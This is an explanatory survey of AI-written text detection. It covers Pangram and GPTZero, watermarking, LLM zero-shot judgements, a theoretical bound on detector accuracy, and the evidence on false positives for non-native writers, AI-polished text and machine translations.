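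In July, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) presented Pangram 4 in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*. One of their aims was more precise labels. They report that the new version is better than version 3 at finding the boundary between human and AI passages and at recognising AI assistance scattered through a human text. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the model is six times larger than its predecessor.

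Pangram's training data start with human-written documents. For each document, an LLM writes a new text on the same topic and also makes partial edits to the original (Ronacher 2026, *Interpreting Pangram*). The detector learns from these examples to label segments as human, AI or a mixture. According to the model card for version 4.1, AI translations and reference lists are outside the detector's scope.

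Detectors with different training can disagree about the same text. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled "human" and half "AI". GPTZero agreed with nearly all the "human" labels, but it classified 108 of the 500 articles labelled "AI" as human.

### Asking an LLM for a verdict

Many people paste a text into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it. This is called zero-shot judgement because the model gets no labelled examples for the task. It differs from a perplexity score, even if the same model produces both, because the judgement is the model's written answer, while perplexity is calculated from the probabilities of the words in the text.

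*CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, prompts a language model to judge whether a post is primarily human-written or AI-generated, with "HUMAN" and "AI" as the only permitted answers. The score is the probability of "AI" divided by the sum of the two answers' probabilities. If the model gives "AI" a probability of 0.6 and "HUMAN" 0.3, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. The benchmark's program also has the model write a short answer, and records an error if the answer doesn't contain exactly one of the two labels.

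A chatbot asked whether a text is machine-written could base its answer on stock phrases, tidy paragraphs or a popular but mistaken belief about AI writing. It might recognise the capybara story as typical chatbot output despite the story's high perplexity. It might also call a clumsy machine translation human because of its mistakes. LLMs were poor judges of translations in tests by Yemanberhan and colleagues. Any explanation a chatbot gives for its verdict is also generated text, not a record of how it reached the answer.

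### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a model's developer adds to text during decoding, so the method works only if the developer cooperates. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the system Anthropic is introducing to comply with the EU's AI Act. When two words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", the choice normally depends on a random number. With the watermark, it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers cannot see the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices in a long passage fit the pattern. Putting a marked text through another translation program replaces the words, so the mark can disappear. A translation by Claude gets a new mark, because Claude chooses every word. Such a translation has a statistical trace even if it contains no stock phrases and Pangram labels it human. The mark indicates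 that Claude probably processed the text, but not who wrote the original. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 as supporting the watermark, but for now only selected organisations can use the detector.

### A limit on every detector

Even the best possible detector cannot separate texts that people and machines are equally likely to write. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two sources differ. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. If the set with the largest difference contains 70% of machine texts and 30% of human ones, TV is 0.4. TV is 0 if people and machines produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

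The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The best curve that this limit allows starts at a recall of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate until recall reaches 100%, and then stays level. The area under it gives the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived:

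AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. If TV is 0.9, the limit is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405, or 0.995. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, which is 40% when TV is 0.2 and 5% when it is 0.9.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder as models get better at imitating people, and their estimates of the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text fell for more advanced models. Users can also reduce TV by having another model paraphrase the text. A watermark, however, can raise TV close to 1 by making the machine's word choices follow a pattern that people would not produce.

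Longer texts also raise TV, because small differences add up. Suppose some feature appears in 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones, independently from one sentence to the next. For a single sentence, TV is 0.2, which limits AUROC to 0.68. For 25 sentences, TV is about 0.69 and the limit is 0.95. For 100 sentences, TV is about 0.96 and the limit is 0.999. Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, proved that even a very small difference makes accurate detection possible with enough independent samples. Sentences in one document, however, are not independent. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the original argument is too pessimistic because it ignores text length and the number of samples.

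The bound doesn't specify how large TV is for real writing, so it doesn't show that detection fails in practice. It can also be used to calculate a minimum TV from a detector's measured AUROC. Glickenhaus and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9916 for Pangram 4, which requires a TV of at least 0.87 for the texts in that test. Mitchell and colleagues also found that DetectGPT worked well on the largest public models they tried. They suggest that TV may not shrink steadily as models grow, and that training methods such as preference training may keep machine text distinct.

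*Who Wrote This?* emphasises that no single value of TV applies to all writing. People write differently in different genres, and a model's output changes with the prompt. The no-trace claim concerns the distance between AI and human translations, which may be much smaller than that between chatbot and human essays.

If a classifier is tested on equal numbers of texts from each class and is right a share *a* of the time, the total variation distance (TV) between the classes is at least 2*a* − 1. For single sentences that Google translated from German to English, García-Romero and colleagues reported accuracies of about 76% with the German source and 64% without it, so the TV is at least about 0.52 with the source and 0.28 without it.

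## How accurate detectors are on text that has not been translated

AI-text detectors earned a bad reputation in 2023. In January, OpenAI released a free classifier that, by its own figures, recognised only 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues published a study that critics of detectors still cite. They tested seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, or about 56 each. The detectors made far fewer mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

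No school could fairly punish anyone based on these results. But they come from testing the early 2023 versions of seven products on 91 essays, and those products seem to have relied heavily on how predictable a text is. Trained detectors such as Pangram work differently, so the 61.3% figure is weak evidence of how they perform.

### Commercial detectors in 2025

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) with an open-source one. The open-source detector is built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and was trained to recognise the output of GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The human texts were 1,992 passages of six kinds, all from before 2020. Four LLMs (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length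 but different wording.

For each detector and genre, the researchers picked the threshold that gave the largest difference between recall and the false positive rate. The false positive rates were as follows:

| Genre (number of human passages) | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon reviews (200) | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews (100) | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
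| Blogs (200) | 199 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 65% |
| News (300) | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Résumés (192) | 790 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Novels (1,000) | 967 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |

The commercial detectors also missed few machine-written texts. Pangram missed 2% of Gemini's restaurant reviews and at most 1% for every other combination of genre and LLM. OriginalityAI and GPTZero also did worst on Gemini's restaurant reviews, missing 4.5% and 7% of them, respectively. RoBERTa missed up to 51%.

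These figures overstate the accuracy of all four detectors, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors. Someone checking a text of unknown origin can't choose a threshold this way. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a score of 0.5 counted as machine-written for a review but human-written for a novel.

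A second analysis avoids this problem by using the same threshold of 0.5 for every genre. The detectors available in 2025 varied widely in accuracy. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages as machine-written and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine texts, depending on the LLM. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the machine texts. OriginalityAI wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages.

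### Larger tests in late 2026

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) combines 24 public datasets into a test of 36,427 documents, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web pages and academic writing. People wrote 11,689 of them without AI, and models supplied both the ideas and the wording of 16,149. Nearly all the rest are human texts that a model rewrote or polished. Pangram 4.1 correctly classified 96.7% of the fully machine-written documents as AI.

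The researchers measured false positives on the 9,687 English documents they trusted to be human-written. They excluded all non-English texts, because some may have involved machine translation, and web pages with defects such as an added AI summary. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687. When the excluded texts were included, it classified 99.9% of the human documents correctly.

A detector that makes no errors in a test can still have a true error rate above zero. If it wrongly flags a share *r* of human-written texts, the chance that it makes no mistake on *n* of them is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, which is 0.03% for 9,687 texts. Zero errors on 9,687 texts is therefore compatible with up to about 3 false positives per 10,000 texts of the same kind.

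The best general-purpose LLMs did about as well as Pangram. Each model was prompted to list its main observations with quotations, weigh them, and then estimate how much of the ideas and the wording came from AI. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of the 9,687 human documents, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about ten each. All three detected at least 97% of the fully machine-written documents.

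LLMs have only recently become good at judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 94%. Some of the cheaper models still do badly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite called 18% of the human documents machine-written, so someone who pastes an essay into a free chatbot may get a much less accurate answer than the best results suggest.

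Desai and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply relying on old dates. Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts included the argument that the text predated LLMs in 9.5% of cases. The researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates. This changed at most four verdicts on the wording for each of the three leading models, no more than rerunning the same prompt did.

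*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tests Pangram on a wider range of human text. To estimate how much of the web is machine-written, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) needed to know how often detectors flag pages too old to have been written by a modern LLM. They drew 670 random pages from each of 30 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl, a public archive, took between 2019 and 2021. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of these 20,100 pages, or 0.01%. The sample is less tidy than a benchmark, since it includes many languages and text from the websites of small businesses, local clubs and government offices.

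In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested a different detector, GPTZero, on texts that no developer could have found online. The texts came from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could make much use of ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged almost nobody. An applicant counted as flagged if any one of the five essays was flagged, so the rate per essay must have been even lower. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants had at least one flagged essay.

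Isley and colleagues counted an essay only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence. This rule keeps false positives down but probably misses many essays in which AI played a smaller part. The study cannot measure recall, because nobody knows which of the later applicants used AI.

### Non-native writers today

The admissions data also allow a direct check for the problem that Liang's team found. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones, or applicants who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores more often than others. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. It had flagged almost no one in either group before ChatGPT was released, so most of this gap probably reflects real differences in AI use. Some applicants may have used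 AI to translate, which the programme's rules also prohibited.

The test of Pangram 4.1 supports the same conclusion. One of its 24 datasets consists of essays by learners of English, and Desai and colleagues list 657 of these essays among the fully human documents. They excluded some texts, but their reasons for doing so probably did not apply to these essays, and Pangram made no mistakes on the texts that remained.

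Free detectors give a much more mixed picture. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing company. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as free of modern AI, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%:

| Detector | Human manuscripts wrongly flagged |
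|---|---:|
| Log-rank (how high each word ranks among a model's predictions) | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% |
| RADAR | 88.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% |
| MAGE | 16.7% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% |

Park and colleagues used each detector as its developers supplied it, without adjusting the threshold for academic prose, so a false positive rate of 100% may mean only that the default threshold was useless for such text. The study also didn't measure how many machine-written manuscripts each detector caught, and a detector that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. It included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show how much of the error comes from writing in a second language. But it does show that non-native academic English need not cause false positives, because one detector almost never flagged the same manuscripts that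 another always flagged.

### How independent the tests are

Most of these studies have some connection to a company whose product they tested. The paper by Desai and colleagues has twelve authors, including Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs and an employee of Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models were among the best performers. Visokay and colleagues used Pangram's detector for free, but they write that the company did not direct their research decisions or see the results before release. GPTZero also gave Isley and colleagues free access. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest. Free access is a much weaker tie than authorship, and the results from the different groups agree closely.

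A bigger concern is that the developers may have trained their detectors on the texts used to test them. Jabarian and Imas took their human passages from well-known public collections, such as Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg novels. Pangram's training data already consisted largely of reviews and books in 2024, so some overlap is likely. The machine-written passages were new, so the results for recall are more trustworthy than those for false positives. All 24 datasets in the 2026 test were also public, many of them before Pangram released version 4.1, and the Common Crawl pages had been online for years.

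Overlap between training and test data can make a detector's recall look much higher. Visokay and colleagues also tested an open model released by Pangram and based on Llama 3.2. Its recall on fully machine-written English seemed to be 90%, but it dropped to 73% when they removed the test texts that came from the same collection as its training data.

Desai and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation for their own results by testing the detectors on texts too new for them to have seen. On 200 stories from after the detectors' training, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles that appeared after the release of every model in the test, the leading LLMs agreed with Pangram 4.1 in 93 to 98% of cases. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human, compared with 0.01% of older text. But nobody knows who wrote these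 articles, so Gemini may have flagged human text by mistake or caught AI text that Pangram missed.

The same uncertainty affects any measurement of false positives on recent writing. Researchers can be confident that a text is human mainly when it is old, but people may now write differently because they read so much machine text. The admissions essays are the best evidence against overlap because they were private, but they too had to predate ChatGPT for a flag to count as an error. The very low false positive rates are therefore best established for writing from before 2023.

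### Where accuracy drops

Short texts give a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas separately examined passages of fewer than 50 words, about 160 from people and 160 from each LLM. Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and GPTZero's reached 3.3%. GPTZero also missed many more machine texts than before, including 20% of Gemini's short restaurant reviews, while Pangram missed 7% of them. Pangram's highest miss rate was 22%, on news by Claude Opus 4, but the published figures imply that this was two of only nine passages. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of the short passages.

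Mathematics limits a writer's choices. There are only a few ways to state that a function is continuous, and formulas leave even less freedom. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, removed proofs and ordinary paragraphs, one at a time, from scientific papers of 2019 to 2021 and asked an LLM to write the missing passage from the rest of the paper. On text extracted from PDF files, in which formulas are often scrambled, Pangram 4 flagged 69% of the ordinary paragraphs by five leading models but only 32% of their proofs. On the original LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians write their papers, it flagged 80% of the paragraphs and 36% of the proofs.

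Part of the problem was the threshold. When Huang and colleagues lowered it until Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human passages, recall on proofs rose to 66% for extracted text and 88% for LaTeX. The adjustment is imprecise because 0.1% of the 3,000 human passages is only three. Still, the higher recall suggests that Pangram's scores contained much more information about mathematical text than its labels did. Pangram's developers had excluded mathematical prompts from their own evaluation. Huang's team also trained a detector on images of mathematical passages, and it recognised 92% of the proofs at the same false positive rate. Machine-written mathematics evidently carries a trace that a detector built for general prose often misses.

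In languages other than English, detectors miss more machine-written text, and researchers know less about their errors. Visokay and colleagues used machine-written texts in nine languages, produced by models from about 2023, and found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English texts, Pangram's open model 36% and Binoculars 15%. More than half of the non-English pages in their web sample were in languages missing from all their collections for checking the detectors. For Arabic, *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* reports that the best commercial detector wrongly flagged 8% of human articles, many times the usual rate for commercial detectors in English. For a language like Kazakh, it is hard even to collect reliable human texts for a test.

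Open-source detectors often fail on texts other than those their developers used to set the threshold. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of Pangram's open model so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the model was responding to page templates as well as to prose. Of the same 20,100 pages, the open model flagged 1,593 and Pangram 4 flagged two.

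A perplexity-based method that works on text from one generation of models may fail on text from the next. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Binoculars recognised fewer than 1% of passages by leading models when set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of human passages. It had recognised about 10% of passages by smaller open models in LaTeX form. A detector can therefore flag almost no human text and still miss most AI text, which makes the near-zero false positive rate in the Wordvice study less reassuring.

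Older machine text can also be difficult for a new detector. RAID, the public collection that Pangram's developers once used as a source of training examples, contains output from many models from 2023 and earlier. Pangram's open model recognised 72% of RAID's machine texts. Pangram 4 missed 4% of the texts that the open model recognised and 36% of the rest, which implies that it missed about 13% overall, several times its miss rate on the 24 datasets.

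Jabarian and Imas also found that deliberate rewriting lowers detection, far more for some detectors than for others.

### Text that a model has polished

If a detector flags AI-polished text, it could be reacting to the better English or to traces of the model. Human editing helps separate the two, because it improves the English without an LLM.

Park's team had copies of 135,389 manuscripts from before and after native speakers at Wordvice edited them. The company lets its editors use grammar checkers for mechanical errors but forbids AI rewriting. The editors typically made about 200 changes to a manuscript but hardly changed its length.

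Among the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, this editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and that of LastDE+ from 19.9% to 27.3%. It lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Binoculars still flagged almost nothing. The paper's tables differ somewhat on the size of these changes, but not on their direction. Heavier editing generally went with larger changes in score. Park and colleagues conclude that some detectors respond to style even when the author and the content stay the same. They tested no commercial detector, so the result may not apply to Pangram or GPTZero. One of the three authors works for Wordvice.

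AI rewriting has a much larger effect. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each. For one it rewrote the abstract alone, for another it also had the full article as context, and for the last it wrote a new abstract from the article. The researchers then ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on everything and counted any score of at least 0.5 as a flag. For the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, these were the results:

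| Version | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64% | 38% |
| Rewritten with the article as context | 80% | 45% |
| New abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |

The results on the originals show that the two detectors rarely mistake ordinary academic prose for machine writing. They do respond strongly to an LLM's wording, as the results on the rewritten versions show, even when a person supplied all the content.

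Karr and colleagues treat the lightest version as a stand-in for the AI help that university rules often allow, and argue that honest students risk punishment for using such help. But their prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human and make at least some changes, which left it free to rewrite every sentence. A student who accepts five corrections to articles and prepositions changes much less, and the experiment doesn't show how often the detectors would flag the resulting text. It also included no student essays or translations.

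Pangram flagged 15% of the 336 original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as AI-written, and GPTZero flagged 9%. These flags may not be errors, because the authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the originals in theology but 2% in chemistry. If theologians' normal style caused the difference, Pangram should also have flagged some of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged none. More AI use in theology is therefore the more likely explanation, unless human style in the field has changed.

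Texts with more long words and academic vocabulary also tended to score higher. But this analysis mixed originals with Gemini's versions, so it cannot show that formal words make a detector flag a person's own writing.

The Arabic study used smaller changes. Ten LLMs each polished 400 human articles from 2020 or earlier at four levels, from 10% to 75%, without changing the meaning. The detector OriginalityAI correctly labelled 92% of the untouched articles as human, but only 12% after Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them at the 10% level. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to answer only "AI" or "Human", labelled 84% of the untouched articles as human and 58% of those polished by Llama 3.

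The percentages describe how much polishing the researchers requested, and the models may have changed more or less. In the study's example of 10% polishing, the model mostly swapped single words for near-synonyms and left the sentences otherwise unchanged. If the other articles looked similar, OriginalityAI was reacting to very few changes. The study also cites an earlier experiment in English by Saha and Feizi, in which twelve detectors likewise had trouble telling minor polishing from major. These findings cover detectors from 2025 or earlier, and the result for one detector in Arabic may not apply to others.

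### Errors and disagreements about what counts as AI writing

A detector is wrong by any definition if it flags an essay written without AI, or labels as human an essay that a chatbot wrote from just a title. When a person wrote the text and AI polished it, whether a flag is an error depends on what the person using the detector wants to know.

Pangram flagged about 197 of the 306 older abstracts after Gemini had rewritten them from the abstract alone. All 197 flags would be false accusations at a university that permits AI rewriting, but correct at one that forbids it, where the detector's errors would be the 109 abstracts it missed. Karr and colleagues report the result both ways, as a 64% risk to honest writers and as a 36% miss rate.

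The companies' definitions also differ. According to Isley and colleagues, GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten. By that standard, it is correct to flag an abstract that Gemini rewrote, although a teacher who reads "AI written" may well think the student contributed nothing. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain amount. Karr's team reduced each detector's output to a score above or below 0.5, which hides these intermediate labels.

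Two detectors can also disagree because they respond to different things. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's open model and Binoculars on 258 English texts that people had co-written with a current LLM, which typically produced 77% of the words. Pangram's model flagged 94% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. Pangram trained its model to detect partial AI involvement, while Binoculars measures how predictable the whole text is, which the human passages can change.

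The 24 datasets raised the same difficulty, because they count any human text that has been through an LLM as AI prose. In the lightest version of one dataset, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. A detector that calls such a text human is marked wrong, though many readers would agree with it. Desai and colleagues therefore did not score Pangram on the 8,539 polished or rewritten documents, and the 97% recall applies only to fully machine-written ones. They did score the leading LLMs, which labelled 81 to 83% of the polished and rewritten documents as AI prose.

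## How detectors judge translated text

When an LLM translates an essay, it chooses nearly all of the words but should add no content. Results for polished essays, in which the LLM changes only some of the words, therefore don't show how a detector will score a translation. Few researchers have tested detectors on translations directly, and the most encouraging result comes from a company that sells AI translations.

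### The test of 500 book passages

In June 2026, the company Translate a Book ran 500 passages from 100 of its translated books through Pangram 3.3.2. *Translating With AI Does Not Trigger AI Detectors* reports that Pangram labelled 495 of them "Human written", two "mostly human, AI assisted", one "AI assisted" and two "AI detected". By comparison, output from an ordinary chat with Claude or ChatGPT scored 100% AI.

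Most passages had 500 to 1,000 words, and 342 of them came from novels. The company used its simplest mode, which is close to a single long prompt asking for a translation. The models were mostly Gemini Flash 3.1, DeepSeek v3 and ChatGPT 5.2. By the company's estimate, Pangram normally labelled a passage human if its score was below about 20%. Average scores were far below that, but they varied by target language:

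| Target language | Passages | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English (US) | 66 | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| Russian | 10 | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| Greek | 5 | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Polish | 67 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Dutch | 115 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| German | 73 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| English (UK) | 10 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The 434 passages that were not in US English had a mean score of 1.6%. In Greek, the one passage that Pangram flagged probably accounts for most of the high mean, since the median is only 0.5%. In US English, the median is almost as high as the mean, so the typical passage had a raised score, even though only one of the 66 received a label other than human.

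The company suggests that Pangram may be more sensitive in US English, but the books could also explain the difference. The US English passages came from about 13 books and the UK English ones from perhaps two, assuming an average of five passages per book. The US group also included most of the short stories, which averaged 12.7% across the whole test. Because language, genre, author and translation model varied together, the test cannot separate their effects.

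Human translations of the same books would have served as a control. If they had also averaged 10%, the LLM would not be the cause. The post also doesn't describe any check that people wrote the originals, so the sample could include a machine-written book.

Five passages out of 500 is 1%, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. That calculation treats the passages as independent, but passages from one book share an author, a subject and usually a translation model. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of passages by

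1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of passages per book and ρ is the correlation between passages from the same book. With five per book and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 500 passages are worth only 167 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 4%.

The 76 English passages are the most relevant to people who write in another language and publish in English. Pangram flagged one of them, but the true rate could be as high as about 7%, even if all 76 were independent.

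The company openly states its commercial interest in the result and calls the test indicative rather than thorough. It also ran one translated text through GPTZero and one text from Google Translate through Pangram. Both scored "100% human", but single texts add very little evidence. The larger studies of GPTZero, on admissions essays and academic abstracts, did not test translations separately, so its error rate on translated text is unknown.

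### Pangram's own figures

Pangram's published tests also suggest that it rarely flags machine translations of human text. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for the version that Translate a Book used, gives a false positive rate of 0.17% on 600 human-written academic texts that had been through Google Translate, compared with 0.02% on 62,971 academic texts in English.

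Translation appears to multiply the error rate by eight, but 0.17% of 600 is one document. The limits of the 95% confidence interval are the rates *r* at which a result this high, or this low, would have a probability of only 2.5%:

lower limit: 1 − (1 − *r*)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.025, so *r* = 0.004%

upper limit: (1 − *r*)⁶⁰⁰ + 600*r*(1 − *r*)⁵⁹⁹ = 0.025, so *r* = 0.93%

The true rate could therefore be as low as 1 in 24,000 or as high as 1 in 108. This range includes the 0.02% rate for English academic writing. At that rate, Pangram would still flag at least one of 600 translations about 11% of the time. The test shows that Pangram doesn't routinely flag Google's translations, but it's too small to show whether translation raises the risk of a false flag.

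The figure also doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because users can ask a chatbot for livelier prose but can't ask Google Translate. The card doesn't list the languages involved or specify which of Pangram's labels count as a false positive.

In the announcement of version 3.3, Pangram (2026) mentions a slight increase in false positives on human text that had gone through Google Translate. But the card for version 3.1, from January, also gives a false positive rate of 0.17% on 600 texts. The increase must have been relative to version 3.2 or have appeared in a different test.

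An experiment in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* is closer to how an author would use a chatbot. The researchers, some of whom work for Pangram, had found suspected AI use in 31% of American newspapers' non-English articles but only 8% of their English ones, and they tested whether machine translation explained the difference. They used GPT-4.1 to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages each, then ran Pangram on the translations. Pangram 2 had labelled 100 of the originals human, 100 mixed and 100 AI-generated. The researchers report that Pangram still generally classified human-written articles as human after translation, though they call this a small-scale check.

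This evidence is useful because an LLM did the translating. But the detector is two generations old, the texts were news, on which Pangram makes few mistakes, and all the translations were out of English. Translation into English, where Translate a Book found the highest scores, has been tested less.

Pangram's *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* nonetheless warns teachers that translation tools may trigger detection because many are built on LLMs, though it gives no rate. The warning is consistent with the low figures, since students may use tools that rewrite as they translate, and even a rare error will affect some students if enough of them use translation tools.

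### How Pangram classifies translations

Pangram has changed its position on translations several times. In *Pangram Text AI Detector now supports Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, and more*, the company's chief technology officer, Emi (2024), called them a "third modality" between human and AI writing. Emi argued that the right label depends on how heavily the translator changed the text and on who is asking. A Spanish teacher may consider a machine-translated assignment dishonest, while a publisher may accept a translated manuscript.

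The same post describes a training step that may explain much of what happened in June 2026. Pangram had less text in other languages than in English, so it ran a small, random part of its training data through Amazon Translate. Developers who alter training examples this way normally keep the original labels, so a human article translated into Hindi would still be labeled human, and a chatbot's would still be labeled AI. Because signs of machine translation would then appear in both groups, the network could not use them to tell the groups apart and would learn to ignore them.

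Emi doesn't specify how Pangram labelled the translated examples, so this explanation is an inference. But the model card for version 3.1 still lists translation among the changes Pangram makes to texts before training.

The same card classes translation as light AI assistance. By this definition, the best label for all 500 of Translate a Book's passages would have been "lightly AI-assisted", and the 495 "Human written" labels were misses. But the company's own test on Google-translated texts counts any flag as a false positive, and by that standard the 495 labels were correct. Version 3.1 also made the "lightly AI-assisted" label harder to trigger, so a translation would be more likely to get a "human" label.

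By May 2026 Pangram no longer treated the question as settled. In its announcement of version 3.3, the company described translation as a popular use of LLMs and said it was experimenting with ways to model and report it. In October, the model card for version 4.1 excluded AI translations from the detector's scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*. That exclusion may have been new. In *Pangram 4*, Utomo (2026) lists the exclusions on the version 4.0 card, which include source code, reference sections and text dominated by mathematics, but not translations. Pangram 4.1 still scores translations, but the company doesn't vouch for the results.

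### Whether the June result holds for Pangram 4

The Decoder reported in the summer that Pangram 3 would be available only until 30 September 2026. Anyone who checks a translation now will probably use version 4, whose labels work differently. In a later copy of its post, Translate a Book cautioned that the figures were a snapshot from June and might not hold for other detectors or models.

According to Utomo, who works for a company that sells an AI writing tool, Pangram 4 labels each part of a document as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, with no separate label for translation. It labels the whole document human only if at least 90% of its characters are in human parts, and AI only if at least 80% are in AI-generated parts. Everything else is "Mixed". A translation with 88% of its characters in human parts and 12% in AI-assisted parts would therefore be labelled "Mixed".

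Some indirect evidence suggests that detectors still don't flag most machine translations. In Pangram's own test, version 4 flagged only 14 of 996,273 human web pages in 104 languages. Earlier research has found that much of the web text in less widely used languages is machine-translated. If 1% of the pages in Pangram's test were translations, version 4 would have flagged at most 14 of nearly 10,000, or 0.14%. Any such translations would mostly come from older NMT systems, however, so this is only weak evidence about LLM translations.

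A direct test suggests the opposite. Olivier Las Vergnas, who wrote *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, had a GPT model translate an abstract from a 2015 issue of *Science* into French. Pangram scored the translation 50% AI. When Las Vergnas removed four subheadings and left the sentences unchanged, the score fell to 32%. The original predates LLMs that could have written it, so either the translation or the layout raised the score. The layout accounts for only part of the increase.

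This exploratory trial tested only one short technical text, probably on version 4.1, so it can't establish an error rate. It does disprove the strongest form of the claim, that LLM translations never affect a detector's score. A proper answer would require running the same translations, along with human translations of the same originals, through the current version. Pangram could easily do this with texts from before 2022.

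### Translations into Kazakh

The most informative independent test concerns Kazakh, a language that Pangram and GPTZero do not officially support. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, published in October 2026, Mansur Ozaman collected 3,811 passages from encyclopedia articles, news, other web pages and student work, all older than ChatGPT. Ozaman compared them with 5,597 passages that nine programs had written, continued, polished, rewritten or translated. The source texts for the translations were Russian web texts from before 2022. The NMT system NLLB translated 198 of them, and two LLMs from the Gemini and Qwen families translated 144.

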